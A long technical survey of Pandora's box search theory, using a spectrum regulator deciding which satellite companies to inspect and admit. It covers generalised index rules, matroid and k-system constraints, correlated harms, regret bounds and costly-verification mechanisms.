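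After a severe first result, the regulator has one uninspected company and nothing better than the status quo, as it would if only one company had applied. In Weitzman's model, these two positions are equivalent. Here, the severe result raises the value of inspecting the remaining company from −0.2 to 0.8, because two severe companies would share the same ceiling on damage.

The planner therefore has to keep track of the harm it found at each candidate, not just the best find so far. Dynamic programming still works for small numbers of candidates. If each harm has two possible levels, every candidate is uninspected, mild or severe, so ten candidates give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations and forty give more than 10¹⁹.

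### A theorem about generalising the rule

Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, prove that the natural way of recalculating the reservation values after every inspection does very little to rescue Weitzman's rule. In their model, the planner's payoff u can depend on everything it has found, not only the best find. For example, a student might benefit from every course taken while looking for a major.

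They make these assumptions about the payoff:

- It is symmetric, so only the values found matter and not which candidates they came from.
- It changes continuously with the finds and never falls when a find improves.
- A find worth 0 is the same as no find.
- It is submodular, so the gain from improving one find never grows as the other finds improve.

A candidate's generalised reservation value is the smallest extra find that would make stopping as good as inspecting that candidate and then stopping. It depends on earlier finds, so the planner recalculates it after each inspection. Under the generalised rule, the planner always inspects the candidate with the highest value and stops when none is above 0. If only the best find counts, this is Weitzman's rule.

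The theorem concerns payoffs for which the generalised rule is optimal whatever the inspection costs and distributions. Any such payoff must have the form

u(all finds) = u(best find) − g(best find) + sum of g(x) over all finds,

where g is some function of a single find. Every inspected candidate then contributes g(x) regardless of the others, and the best one adds a bonus of u(x) − g(x). The planner collects g(x) whether or not it finds something better later, so it can subtract the average of g(x) from the inspection cost. This leaves an ordinary Pandora's problem with inspection cost k − E[g(x)] and net value u(x) − g(x). Weitzman's original rule solves it, so the generalised rule was not needed.

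Olszewski and Weber prove this by constructing a counterexample for every other payoff. Their main construction uses candidates whose values are known in advance, so inspecting one only means paying its fee. Suppose two companies serve the same customers, so their combined value cannot exceed 10. The first is certain to be worth 6 and costs 3 to inspect, and the second is certain to be worth 9 and costs 4. If the searcher already had a find worth 7, the limit would leave room for only 3 more, which just covers the first company's fee, so that company's generalised reservation value is 7. By the same reasoning, the second company's is 6. The rule is therefore to inspect the first company and then stop, for a payoff of 3, but inspecting only the second would earn 5. The rule does worse because the limit makes both reservation values depend only on the fees, so they don't reflect the second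 company's higher value.

The example with a ceiling on losses falls outside the theorem because its payoff is not submodular. Finding a severe company adds nothing if the regulator has found no other company, but it adds 2 if the regulator has already found another severe one. The payoff meets the other assumptions, since the companies are interchangeable and a milder harm never makes the regulator worse off. The direct comparison between one applicant and two, rather than the theorem, therefore explains why indices fail in that example.

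Simple rules can also be optimal in some problems that the theorem seems to exclude. The theorem requires the generalised rule to work for all costs and distributions, but Olszewski and Weber report elsewhere that the rule can be optimal in a narrower set of problems, where the ranking of uninspected candidates never changes with what the planner finds. The theorem also does not exclude every other index. For example, when the regulator has two places for A, B and C, all three companies start with an infinite generalised reservation value, because one extra find, however good, would still leave a place free. The generalised rule would then allow the regulator to start with C, which yields at most 13.78. Weitzman's ordinary reservation values give the correct order, which yields 14.14.

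### Choosing several candidates under constraints

Some interactions are simple enough to write as a list of permitted sets of candidates. If two satellites would jam each other completely, the regulator can rule out admitting both and otherwise add up the net values of the satellites it admits. Singla (2017), in *The Price of Information in Combinatorial Optimization*, studies how to inspect candidates when the planner must choose a permitted set.

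Weitzman's approach remains exactly optimal if the permitted sets form a matroid. That requires every subset of a permitted set to be permitted too. It also requires that, whenever one permitted set is larger than another, the planner can add some member of the larger set to the smaller one and still have a permitted set. A limit of m candidates gives a matroid, and so does a separate limit for each region if every candidate belongs to one region.

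The planner gives each candidate an index, which is its reservation value before inspection and its net value afterwards. At each step, the planner selects the candidate with the highest index among those that would still fit, then inspects it if it is uninspected or admits it permanently if it has already been inspected. It stops when no remaining candidate that would fit has a positive index.

The proof extends the investor argument used for Weitzman's rule. On average, no plan can earn more than the best permitted set is worth when each candidate is counted at its capped value. In a matroid, a planner who knew the capped values could find this set greedily, by repeatedly adding the candidate with the highest capped value among those that still fit. The procedure above admits the same candidates without knowing the capped values in advance, and it never rejects an inspected candidate whose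 value exceeds its cap.

Singla calls a method frugal if it builds a set one member at a time and never removes anyone. By the general theorem, any frugal method that guarantees a certain share of the best value when information is free has a version that guarantees the same share of the best payoff when information is costly. For matroids, the share is 100 per cent.

Conflicts between particular pairs can break the matroid condition. Suppose B cannot operate alongside A or C, but A and C can operate together. The set {A, C} is larger than {B}, yet the regulator can add neither A nor C to {B}. Under the frugal procedure, the regulator inspects B first and, if B is harmless, admits it, which rules out A and C. This yields 10.4 on average, less than the 11.8 from ignoring B and inspecting A and C.

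The best plan is to inspect A first. If A is harmless, the regulator inspects C next, because A and C can share the band. If A is harmful, the regulator inspects B next, and then C only if B is also harmful. This plan yields 12.16. The best order is therefore adaptive, even though the harms are independent and inspection is required. The frugal procedure achieves about 86 per cent of the optimum here, which is well above its guarantee.

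That guarantee depends on how much an early choice can block later ones. Within a group of candidates, a permitted set is full if the planner can add nobody else from the group. If the largest full set in every group is at most k̂ times the size of the smallest, the constraint is a k̂-system, and the frugal procedure achieves at least 1/k̂ of the optimum. In the conflict example, k̂ is 2 because {B} and {A, C} are both full.

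Chawla's 2026 survey talk, *Optimization with Costly Information*, includes a table of guarantees for several kinds of constraint. The last column covers problems in which the planner can choose how to inspect a candidate, for instance with a partial check first, or can approve it unverified.

| Constraint on who may be admitted | Share guaranteed with one required inspection | Share guaranteed with a choice of inspections |
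|---|---|---|
| Matroid | 100% | 63% |
| k̂-system | 1/k̂ | 1/(k̂ + 1) |
| Total size of those admitted, such as bandwidth | 50% | 32% |
| Matching between two groups, such as companies and bands | 66% | 34% |

These guarantees cover whole classes of problem, and special cases can be easier. With a single place and simple optional inspection, committing policies achieve 80 per cent, as described above. Singla's original guarantee for matching was 50 per cent, the most that repeatedly taking the best remaining pair can guarantee. The 66 per cent for matching between two groups comes from later work. For the size limit, Singla's method tosses a coin to decide whether to rank candidates by value per unit of size or look for the single best one, because either choice alone can do very badly. *The Markovian Price of Information*, which Singla co-wrote, extends the frugal method to inspections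 with several fixed stages, with the same guarantees.

A planner may instead have to admit enough candidates to meet some need, and want to minimise harm plus inspection costs. The frugal method is again optimal for matroids, where the planner must fill all the available places. If each candidate serves certain regions and every region must be served, the method's total is at most f times the lowest achievable, where f is the largest number of candidates serving any one region.

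The problem is harder when the number of inspections is limited, a case in which Weitzman had shown that his rule can fail. When only one candidate can be admitted and at most m can be inspected, Singla gives an algorithm that guarantees at least a sixth of the optimum.

None of this covers the ceiling on losses. Singla's framework allows the payoff to include an extra term for the combination of candidates admitted, but that term may not depend on what the inspections found. The saving under the ceiling depends on the findings, since admitting two companies together saves 8 if both are severe and 0 if both are mild. If an arbitrary submodular payoff replaces the sum of net values, no efficient method can guarantee much more than about 1/√n of the optimum with n candidates, even if the planner knows every value in advance. A ceiling on losses has more structure than an arbitrary submodular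 payoff, so this bound does not prove that the ceiling is equally hard. Chawla lists non-linear payoffs among the open problems.

### Matching when one side is harmed

In the matching problems above, one inspection reveals everything about a pair. A regulator that assigns companies to bands may need two inspections for each pair, one to learn how much the company would gain and another to learn how much the band's present users would lose. Because the second value is negative, the methods that work when both sides benefit fail here. *Matching with Nested and Bundled Pandora Boxes*, by Bowers and Waggoner, still guarantees a quarter of the best achievable payoff.

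In this method, the planner tosses a coin for each pair to decide which of its two inspections must come first. Every pair then has a fixed sequence of inspections, so the planner can compute an index for each stage. The planner repeatedly takes the next step for the pair with the highest index, and drops any pair that conflicts with a match already made.

For any fixed set of sequences, the greedy method earns at least half as much as the best plan that follows the same sequences. An unrestricted plan inspects each pair in one order or the other, so its payoff is at most the sum of what the best plans earn under one set of sequences and under the reverse set. The greedy method earns at least half of each amount, so its average payoff over the two sets is at least a quarter of the optimum. A version without coin tosses compares one set of sequences with its reverse and uses the better one.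 Both guarantees hold even if the gain and the harm within a pair are correlated.

Bowers and Waggoner also show that three simpler approaches guarantee nothing. One is to make both inspections of a pair together. Suppose a company can use one of 100 bands. A first check on each band costs 0.01 and has a 1 per cent chance of finding that the band is worth 100 to the company; otherwise it finds that the band is worth nothing to the company. A second check costs 1 and always finds that the match is worth 1 to the band. A planner who has to buy the checks in pairs earns at most 1 on average. A planner who makes all the first checks, then a second check only if one of them succeeds, earns about 62 on average.

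A second approach that fails is to compute separate indices for the company's side and the band's side without considering how the two values combine. The third is to choose the order of inspection for each pair from that pair's features alone. A counterexample shows that the right order also depends on the rest of the market. If there is no alternative to the match, a high value on one side is enough to make it worthwhile, so the planner should check that side first. If there is a good alternative, the match is worthwhile only when both sides turn out well, so the planner should first check the side less likely to turn out well.

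It is not known whether an efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum for this problem.

### When inspection costs do not add up

The cost of inspecting one candidate can also depend on which others are inspected. Once a team has taken its instruments to a telescope, measuring a second company costs less than measuring the first. *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost* (Berger, Ezra and colleagues, 2023) lets the total cost depend on the whole set of candidates inspected.

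In one of their examples, two candidates each have a 1/3 chance of being worth 2 and are otherwise worth 0. Inspecting either one costs 1, after which the other is free to inspect. Each has a reservation value of 2 − 3 = −1, so Weitzman's rule would inspect neither. Inspecting both finds at least one candidate worth 2 with probability 5/9 and earns 10/9 − 1 = 1/9 on average. As with the ceiling on losses, neither candidate is worth inspecting on its own.

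Part of Weitzman's result still holds if inspection costs are submodular, meaning that the extra cost of inspecting a candidate never rises as the planner inspects more of the others. Berger and colleagues prove that some optimal plan still follows a fixed order, and that what the planner finds determines only when to stop. They first prove this for candidates that either succeed, with a known value, or are worth nothing. For these, it is optimal to inspect candidates from a list made in advance and stop at the first success. They then extend the proof to other candidates by approximating each one with a group of these simple ones.

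With other kinds of cost, the best order may be adaptive, meaning that it depends on what earlier inspections reveal. Suppose candidate 1 is worth 10 or 0 and candidate 2 is worth 12 or 0, each with equal probability, while candidate 3 is certain to be worth 10. Inspections are free, except that inspecting both 2 and 3 costs 20, perhaps because they need incompatible equipment. The planner should inspect candidate 1 first. If it is worth 10, the planner should inspect candidate 2 next, since candidate 1 is still available if candidate 2 is worth 0. If candidate 1 is worth 0, the planner should go on to candidate 3. This plan earns 10.5 on average, while one that always goes on to the same second candidate earns at most 10. Berger and colleagues show that an adaptive order can be necessary even if inspecting two groups together never costs more than inspecting them separately.

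Even when a fixed order is optimal, finding it can be hard. For submodular costs, Berger and colleagues prove that just deciding whether any plan has a positive expected payoff can require a number of cost queries that grows faster than any power of the number of candidates. No method that makes fewer queries can guarantee any fraction of the optimal payoff. This result applies when the planner can learn about costs only by querying one set at a time, so it does not rule out faster methods for costs with a simple known structure.

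Singla obtains guarantees when the planner can buy inspections in groups at listed prices. If the groups do not overlap, the planner can treat each group as a single candidate worth as much as its best member, and Weitzman's rule is optimal. If they do overlap, an efficient method guarantees 1/(3(ℓ + 1)) of the optimum, where ℓ is the size of the largest group, or one ninth when ℓ is two.

The problem is easier still if the regulator pays a single set-up fee F before its first measurement, and then the usual separate cost of each measurement. Once it has paid F, the fee no longer affects its decisions, so it should follow Weitzman's rule. It only has to decide at the start whether the search is worth more than F. With one place for A, B and C, it should pay if F is below 8.24.

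## What if inspecting one candidate reveals something about the others?

Two candidates' harms can be linked even when neither affects the other. If two satellite companies buy the same transmitter, or want to broadcast over the same telescope, measuring one company's interference helps predict the other's. A candidate's reservation value counts only its own harm and leaves out what inspecting it reveals about the candidates still waiting, so Weitzman's rule can go wrong even with one place to fill and inspection costs that add up.

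### A candidate inspected only for what it reveals

Suppose company A wants to fly a small test satellite and company B a large commercial one. Both use the same model of transmitter, which is either clean or leaky, with equal probability. The regulator can admit at most one company and must inspect it before admitting it.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit b | 1 | 12 |
| Harm if the transmitter is clean | 2 | 0 |
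| Harm if the transmitter is leaky | 20 | 20 |
| Inspection cost k | 0.5 | 4 |

A does more harm than good in either case, so the regulator will never admit it. A's reservation value is −2 and B's is 4, so under Weitzman's rule the regulator skips A and inspects B, even though measuring A is a cheap way to find out about B.

| Plan | Expected payoff, same transmitter | Expected payoff, unrelated transmitters |
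|---|---|---|
| Inspect B only | 2 | 2 |
| Inspect A; inspect B only if A's transmitter is clean | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Inspect A, then B regardless | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each company's own probabilities and costs are the same in both columns, yet the regulator should start with A in one case and B in the other. An index computed only from a candidate's own features cannot distinguish the two cases. More generally, Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Staged Pandora's Box* that no rule based only on the candidates' separate distributions is always optimal when one candidate's result carries information about others.

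If inspecting B cost 7 instead of 4, B would not be worth inspecting on its own, and A would still not be worth admitting. But the regulator should inspect A, then inspect B if the transmitter is clean, for an average payoff of 2. This plan is worthwhile as long as inspecting A costs less than 2.5, so lowering that cost can raise B's chance of admission from zero to one half. Ke and Lin (2019), in *Informational Complementarity*, find a similar effect among shoppers: when competing products share an attribute that buyers are unsure about, a lower price for one product can increase demand for the others. *Feasible Search Behavior* also cites *Search with Interdependent Values* (Bao, Li and Yu, 2022) on searchers who learn about other products while viewing one.

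The hint is even more useful if the regulator may approve B without inspecting it, because doing so after a clean result from A raises the average payoff to 5.5.

### Where the capped-value proof fails

In the investor's deal behind Weitzman's rule, the investor pays B's inspection fee of 4 and collects B's surplus. The deal is fair because the surplus is 8 half the time.

After measuring A, the regulator inspects B only when the transmitter is clean. The investor then collects 8 every time it pays 4, so the regulator does better without the deal. The proof limits the regulator's payoff to the expected highest capped value, which is 2 here, but the regulator can earn 3.5. The proof fails because it relies on the claim that results from other candidates leave B's probabilities unchanged.

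An index rule can still be optimal if the candidates fall into groups and inspecting one group reveals nothing about the others. Vu and colleagues study candidates that the planner inspects in several stages, where each result may change the odds only for later stages of the same candidate. They prove that the planner should always continue with the candidate that has the highest index, and stop when no index exceeds the best find so far. A group of companies inspected in a fixed order has the same structure, with each company as a stage, so the regulator can compute one index for each group.

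This index must account for more than the next inspection. For A and B as a group, with A measured first, the index z solves 0.5 = 0.5 × (12 − 4 − z), so z = 7. The regulator should therefore measure A even if it already has a fallback worth 6, whereas measuring B directly is worthwhile only if the fallback is worth less than 4.

When a result in one group reveals something about the others, the planner can recalculate every index after each result and otherwise treat the groups as independent. Vu and colleagues show that the loss from doing this depends on how much a result in one group changes the value of the others. The loss could be large if every group contains the same transmitter. Scully and Terenin expect index policies to perform well, but not optimally, in most of the harder variants of Pandora's problem.

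### What a bad result means for the rest

Correlation also affects when to stop. Suppose two companies each bring a benefit of 10, cause harm of 0 or 20 with equal probability, and cost 2 to inspect. Each has a reservation value of 6, regardless of how their harms are correlated.

| Relation between the harms | Chance that at least one company is harmless | Best plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
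| Always the same | 1/2 | Inspect one company, then stop | 3 |
| Independent | 3/4 | Inspect one; if it is harmful, inspect the other | 4.5 |
| Always opposite | 1 | Inspect one; if it is harmful, inspect the other | 7 |

If the harms are always the same, Weitzman's rule wastes a second inspection after every bad result and earns only 2. The harms would be opposite if, for example, both companies had tried to buy the only shielded transmitter on the market. A bad result for one company would then imply that the other's result is good.

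A shared cause therefore makes each inspection more informative, but it also makes it more likely that all the candidates are harmful at once. In the first example, only the information matters, because the regulator would never admit A. In the second, the regulator would be willing to admit either company, and sharing a transmitter lowers the regulator's payoff from 4.5 to 3.

### Minimising harm plus inspection costs

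Most results on correlated candidates concern the loss-minimising form of the problem, in which the planner must admit somebody and tries to minimise the average total of harm and inspection costs. This form suits a regulator concerned mainly with harm. The regulator can still refuse everybody if it adds refusal to the list as a candidate that costs nothing to inspect and whose "harm" is the benefit forgone. If benefits differ, it also counts each candidate's shortfall from the largest benefit as harm.

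For companies A and B with the same transmitter, the largest benefit is 12, so refusing both has a loss of 12. Inspecting B and refusing it if it is harmful has an average total of 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10. Starting with A lowers the average total to 8.5. These totals are 12 minus the earlier payoffs of 2 and 3.5, so the best plan is the same in both forms.

The payoff-maximising and loss-minimising forms differ when the planner accepts an approximate solution, because a modest error in the losses can eliminate the payoff. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025) report in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* that earlier work showed no bounded guarantee is possible for the payoff-maximising form with correlated values. For the loss-minimising form, several methods come within a constant factor of a suitable benchmark.

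### Fixed and adaptive orders

That benchmark is usually the best fixed-order policy. Such a policy sets the order of candidates before the first inspection and uses the results only to decide when to stop. A fully adaptive policy can also use the results to choose which candidate to inspect next. When harms are independent and inspection is required, Weitzman's rule has a fixed order, and no adaptive policy can do better. The best plan for A and B also has a fixed order, since the regulator always starts with A and uses the result only to decide whether to continue.

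When the candidates' harms are correlated, a fixed inspection order can be far worse than an adaptive one. Suppose that one of 100 companies, chosen uniformly at random, is harmless and each of the others would do a harm of 1,000. Each inspection costs 1. Another company is always too harmful to admit, but the exact size of its harm reveals which of the 100 is harmless. An adaptive planner inspects that company first and then the harmless one, for a total cost of 2. A planner with a fixed order inspects the 100 companies one by one until it finds the harmless one, for an average total of 50.5. The ratio between the two totals grows without limit as the number of companies increases.

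To use such a clue, the planner has to know what each harm level implies about the other candidates. The planner cannot learn this from past data if there are so many possible levels that the same one seldom appears twice. In *Pandora's Box with Correlations*, Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019) found that a planner working from sampled data cannot efficiently guarantee an approximation factor, relative to the best adaptive policy, that is substantially better than one proportional to the number of boxes. They therefore compared against the best fixed-order policy and gave the first approximation guarantee for correlated boxes.

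A guarantee against this benchmark does not show how much an adaptive planner could save. In the example with 100 companies, a method could match the best fixed order and still cost 25 times as much as necessary.

### Guarantees against the best fixed order

Even the best fixed order is hard to find. Suppose there are twelve equally likely scenarios, each specifying the harm of every candidate. Company A is harmless in scenarios 1 to 6, company B in scenarios 7 to 12, and company C in scenarios 1 to 3 and 7 to 10. In all other scenarios, each company is far too harmful to admit. Each inspection costs 1.

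The planner should inspect A and then, if necessary, B, leaving out C even though it is the company most likely to be harmless. B is harmless whenever A is harmful, so this order always finds a harmless company, and it takes 1.5 inspections on average. Suppose the planner starts with C instead. If C is harmful, five scenarios remain. A is harmless in three of them and B in two, so the planner inspects A next and then, if necessary, B. This order takes 19/12, or about 1.58, inspections on average.

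This is an instance of min-sum set cover, the problem of ordering sets so that each element first appears as early as possible on average. Each company is a set containing the scenarios in which it is harmless. Adaptive orders have no advantage here, because the planner continues only after bad results, and all bad results look alike. The greedy method always picks the set that covers the most uncovered elements, and the average position it achieves is at most four times the lowest possible. Feige and others proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P equals NP.

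For their general result, Chawla and colleagues rounded each harm to either zero or infinity, ordered the candidates with the greedy method, and added a stopping rule borrowed from the problem of whether to rent skis or buy them. The average total is at most 9.22 times that of the best fixed order.

Gergatsouli and Tzamos then lowered the factor to 4.43 with a version of Weitzman's rule. The planner calculates every candidate's harm threshold t and inspects the candidate with the lowest one. It stops if the harm it finds is at or below that threshold. Otherwise, it rules out every scenario in which it would have stopped and recalculates the remaining thresholds. In the example with twelve scenarios, C's threshold is 12/7, or about 1.7, and the others' are 2, so the rule starts with C. It then makes the same choices as the greedy method and does about 6 per cent worse than the best order.

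The updated thresholds still measure only what a candidate is worth when admitted. In the example with the shared transmitter, this rule would therefore inspect B first rather than A, for a total of 10 instead of 8.5.

Bansal and colleagues lowered the approximation factor to 4, which is the best possible because the problem includes min-sum set cover as a special case.

1. The planner solves an easier problem in which it may divide each unit of time among several candidates, for example by spending half of it on A and half on B. Any fixed order is also a schedule of this kind, so the best schedule's total is no higher than that of the best fixed order.
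2. The planner turns the schedule into an actual order at random. On an imaginary clock, each candidate arrives at random moments, at a rate derived from the share of time that the schedule gives it. The planner inspects candidates in the order of their first arrival.
3. The planner stops when the time on the clock is at least half the lowest harm it has found. Time, harm and inspection costs are all in the same units, so with a harm of 6 in hand, the planner stops once the clock reaches 3.

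The stopping rule balances the cost of further inspections against the harm the planner would accept by stopping. Randomness helps because any single order may do badly in some scenarios. Bansal and colleagues bound the average total in each scenario separately, whereas earlier proofs had to offset bad scenarios against good ones.

The first step needs only a manageable number of sampled scenarios, so the planner need not know the whole joint distribution. But a factor of 4 is a weak guarantee for a regulator who can refuse everybody. With A and B, the lowest total is 8.5, so the method could have a total of 34 and still meet the guarantee, whereas refusing both companies has a loss of only 12. The guarantee matters more to a planner who has to admit somebody. It also describes the worst case, so the method may do much better in a typical problem.

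### Guarantees against the best adaptive policy

In *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021), Chawla, Gergatsouli, McMahan and Tzamos compare policies with the best fully adaptive policy. They prove that the problem is essentially equivalent to the uniform decision tree problem. In that problem, a doctor knows that a patient has one of m equally likely diseases, knows what result each test would give for each disease, and wants to identify the disease at the lowest average testing cost.

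A decision-tree problem, such as diagnosing a patient through a series of tests, can be rewritten as a Pandora's problem. Each test becomes a candidate that is too harmful to admit but whose exact harm reveals the test result. Each disease becomes a candidate that is harmless only if the patient has that disease. To find a harmless candidate at low inspection cost, the planner has to work out which disease the patient has. It is less obvious that a Pandora's problem can be rewritten as a decision-tree problem, because the planner may find an acceptable candidate without learning the exact scenario.

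Because of the equivalence, an approximation guarantee for one problem also holds for the other, up to factors that grow extremely slowly. A fast algorithm can therefore come within a factor of about log m of the best adaptive policy, where m is the number of scenarios. For 1,000 scenarios, log m is about 7. A constant factor is possible in subexponential time, but that can still be far too long in practice. No one knows whether a fast algorithm can achieve a constant factor for either problem.

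| Method | Benchmark | Average total, as a multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | Best fixed order | 9.22 |
| Gergatsouli and Tzamos | Best fixed order | 4.43 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Best fixed order | 4 |
| Fast algorithms for decision trees | Best adaptive policy | About log m |
| Subexponential algorithms for decision trees | Best adaptive policy | A constant |

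One conclusion in the 2021 paper no longer has its original support. The paper argued that approximating the optimum within a factor that grows with the number of scenarios, however slowly, is not NP-hard. Its argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. If the approximation were NP-hard, one could translate 3-SAT into a Pandora's problem and solve it with the subexponential algorithm, contradicting the hypothesis. But an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

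This removes one reason for thinking that the approximation isn't NP-hard, but it does not show that it is. A weaker assumption about 3-SAT might restore the argument. The other results in this section do not depend on the hypothesis. The equivalence with decision trees is a translation between two problems, and the proof that no fast algorithm can beat a factor of 4 assumes only that P differs from NP, which is unproven.

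### Learning the distributions during a search

So far, the planner has known the probability of every scenario. A regulator facing a new technology may not know how often its harms are severe. If so, the regulator also learns about the distribution of harms from every inspection.

*Feasible Search Behavior* credits Adam (2001) with extending Weitzman's model to searchers who learn about other candidates from each inspection. Adam's rule keeps the reservation value but recalculates it as the searcher's beliefs change. The resulting decisions can look inconsistent. Suppose a manufacturer's satellites either all have a net value of 4, or are each equally likely to be worth 6 or 10. The regulator does not know which case holds, and each inspection costs 1. If the first satellite is worth 4, the others must be too, so the reservation value of another one is 3 and the regulator stops. If the first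 is worth 6, the next has an even chance of being worth 10, so its reservation value is 8 and the regulator continues. The regulator thus accepts a satellite worth 4 but keeps searching after finding one worth 6, because finding a 6 raises the expected value of the rest.

### Learning over repeated rounds

A regulator that awards licences every year can also use what it learns in one round in later rounds. *Improved Regret and Contextual Linear Extension for Pandora's Box and Prophet Inequality* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner who faces n boxes in every round. Each box's distribution is unknown and stays the same across rounds, but its contents are drawn afresh each time. The planner sees only the contents of the boxes it opens. Its regret is how far its total expected payoff over all rounds falls short of what it would be if the planner knew the distributions and followed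 the best policy.

Hu and Ghuge (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, extend the bound of Liu and colleagues from Pandora's problem to a large class of similar problems. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly in proportion to √(nT), so quadrupling the number of rounds only about doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per round. An earlier general method, also from 2026, had a bound proportional to n instead of √n. Hu and Ghuge prove that no method can improve on √(nT) by more than logarithmic factors, even if the planner sees the contents of every box after each round.

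In their method, the planner estimates each candidate's distribution from past inspections, then optimistically shifts the estimate in the candidate's favour, by more if it has inspected that candidate less often. It follows the policy that would be best if the shifted estimates were true. Rarely inspected candidates therefore move up the order until there are enough results to judge them fairly.

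When inspection is required, the planner sees a candidate's actual harm before admitting it, so being too optimistic about how harmless an unfamiliar candidate is mostly leads to wasted inspections. If the planner could approve candidates without inspecting them, the same optimism could lead it to admit a harmful one.

The logarithmic factors matter in practice. With ten candidates, Hu and Ghuge's bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 22,000 rounds, even if the constant they leave unspecified is as low as 1, so it is of no use to a regulator that awards one licence a year. However, the bound covers the worst case, and their method was competitive with earlier ones in computational experiments.

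These regret bounds also assume that the harms are independent, so they do not cover companies with the same transmitter. The method of Bansal and colleagues allows for correlation, but it needs samples that include the harm of every candidate in a scenario. A regulator that stopped each past search at the first good result would have only some of these harms on record.

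## What if the harm is someone's private knowledge and can be misreported?

The sections so far assume that nobody knows a candidate's harm until the planner pays to inspect it. In practice, somebody often knows it already. A satellite company has test data on its own transmitter, and astronomers know how badly a given signal spoils their observations. The planner could avoid many inspections by asking them. But a company that wants a licence has a reason to understate the harm, and astronomers who want the band to themselves have a reason to overstate it.

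In Weitzman's problem, the planner inspects to get information it lacks. A planner who receives truthful reports already knows the harm, and inspects only to remove any gain from lying. In economics, a mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns reports and inspection results into decisions. A mechanism is incentive compatible if nobody gains by lying.

### The favoured candidate

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, solved the case in which each candidate knows exactly what admitting it would be worth to the planner. Every candidate wants to be admitted, whatever its harm, and no money changes hands. Checking a candidate's report costs the planner k and always reveals the truth, but the planner can punish a liar only by refusing it. Their examples include a government deciding which town gets a hospital and an agency deciding which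 researcher gets a grant.

The best mechanism has a favoured candidate and a threshold. The planner asks every candidate for its net value x and subtracts the cost k of checking that candidate to get a net report, x − k. The planner admits the favoured candidate without checking anyone if no other candidate's net report is above the threshold. Otherwise, it checks the candidate with the highest net report, which may be the favoured one, and admits that candidate if the report was true.

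Suppose companies A and B each bring a benefit of 1 and cause harm that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so each company's net value is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Checking A costs 0.08 and checking B costs 0.02.

To find the threshold, suppose A is the favoured company and B's net report is v. The regulator can admit A unchecked, which yields 0.5 on average. Or it can ask A for a report too and check the company with the higher net report, which yields E[max(x − 0.08, v)], where x is A's net value. The two averages are equal when v is 0.32.

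In general, the threshold is w − k, where k is the favoured candidate's checking cost and w is its backup value, the solution to k = E[max(w − x, 0)]. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the same number later appeared in Doval's search model. For net values spread evenly between 0 and 1, w = √(2k), which is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. The planner should favour the candidate with the highest w − k, which is 0.32 for A and 0.18 for B. The regulator therefore favours A, the company that is more expensive to check, and sets the threshold at 0.32.

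If B claims a net value below 0.34, the regulator admits A unchecked. If B claims more, the regulator checks whichever company claims the higher net value.

Neither company can gain by lying, whatever the other reports. If B's claim is below 0.34, A gets in regardless of its own report. If B's claim is higher, a company gets in only if it has the highest net report and passes a check. A company that exaggerated to get the highest net report would fail that check.

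| Plan | Average number of inspections | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No reports, inspection required (Weitzman's rule) | 1.6 | 0.588 |
| No reports, inspection optional (Doval's rule) | 1.2 | 0.609 |
| Reports; always check the higher net report | 1 | 0.618 |
| Reports; favour B, with a threshold of 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.622 |
| Reports; favour A, with a threshold of 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.635 |
| The regulator knows both harms | 0 | 0.667 |

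### Why one check is enough

In Weitzman's problem, a planner with these two companies often inspects both, because inspecting B reveals new information, and a disappointing result makes A worth inspecting. Under the favoured-candidate mechanism, the planner checks at most one company. The reports already rank the candidates, and since everyone tells the truth, the check always confirms what the planner believed.

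Checking a candidate that the planner is about to refuse would also be pointless. The worst punishment for lying is refusal, so a check cannot deter a candidate whose report would lead to refusal anyway. The planner therefore needs to check only one report, the winner's.

The mathematics is unusually simple because a liar's prospects do not depend on the truth. Let p(x) be a candidate's chance of admission if it reports x, and q(x) the chance that the planner both checks and admits it after that report. Anyone who falsely reports x gets in only if the planner doesn't check, which has probability p(x) − q(x). Let φ be the lowest chance of admission that any honest report brings. Honesty is then the best policy for everyone exactly when

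p(x) − q(x) ≤ φ for every x.

Checks cost money, so the planner makes as few as this condition allows and sets q(x) = p(x) − φ. Its expected payoff becomes the sum over candidates of

E[p(x)(x − k)] + φk.

The last term is what the planner saves by guaranteeing a candidate some chance of admission. A candidate with a larger guarantee has less to gain from lying and needs fewer checks, but the planner will sometimes admit the wrong candidate because of the guarantee. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the planner should give one candidate as large a guarantee as the threshold permits and give the others none. In the example, A's guarantee is 0.34, the chance that B's claim falls short.

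### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The features that make a candidate favoured are nearly the opposite of those that put it early in Weitzman's order. A higher inspection cost moves a candidate later in the order but makes it more likely to be favoured, because the planner checks the favoured candidate least. More uncertainty about a candidate's harm moves it earlier but makes it less likely to be favoured, because checking it is more valuable.

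The two rules also depend on different parts of the distribution. The choice of a favoured candidate depends on how bad a candidate's worst harms are, whereas Weitzman's order does not. But that choice doesn't depend on how good the best outcomes are, since changes to the distribution above w leave w unchanged.

If net values can be negative, the status quo can also be favoured, with a value of 0 and no checking cost. When w − k is negative for every candidate, the planner admits nobody unless some candidate claims a net value greater than the cost of checking it, much like the presumption against entry in a protected radio band. A favoured candidate must have a positive average net value, but the planner will sometimes admit it unchecked when it does more harm than good.

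A favoured candidate can still be unlikely to win. In one of the paper's examples, the favoured candidate is worth 1 on average and is very costly to check, while its rival is worth between 0.99 and 1.99 and costs almost nothing to check. The favoured candidate wins only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time.

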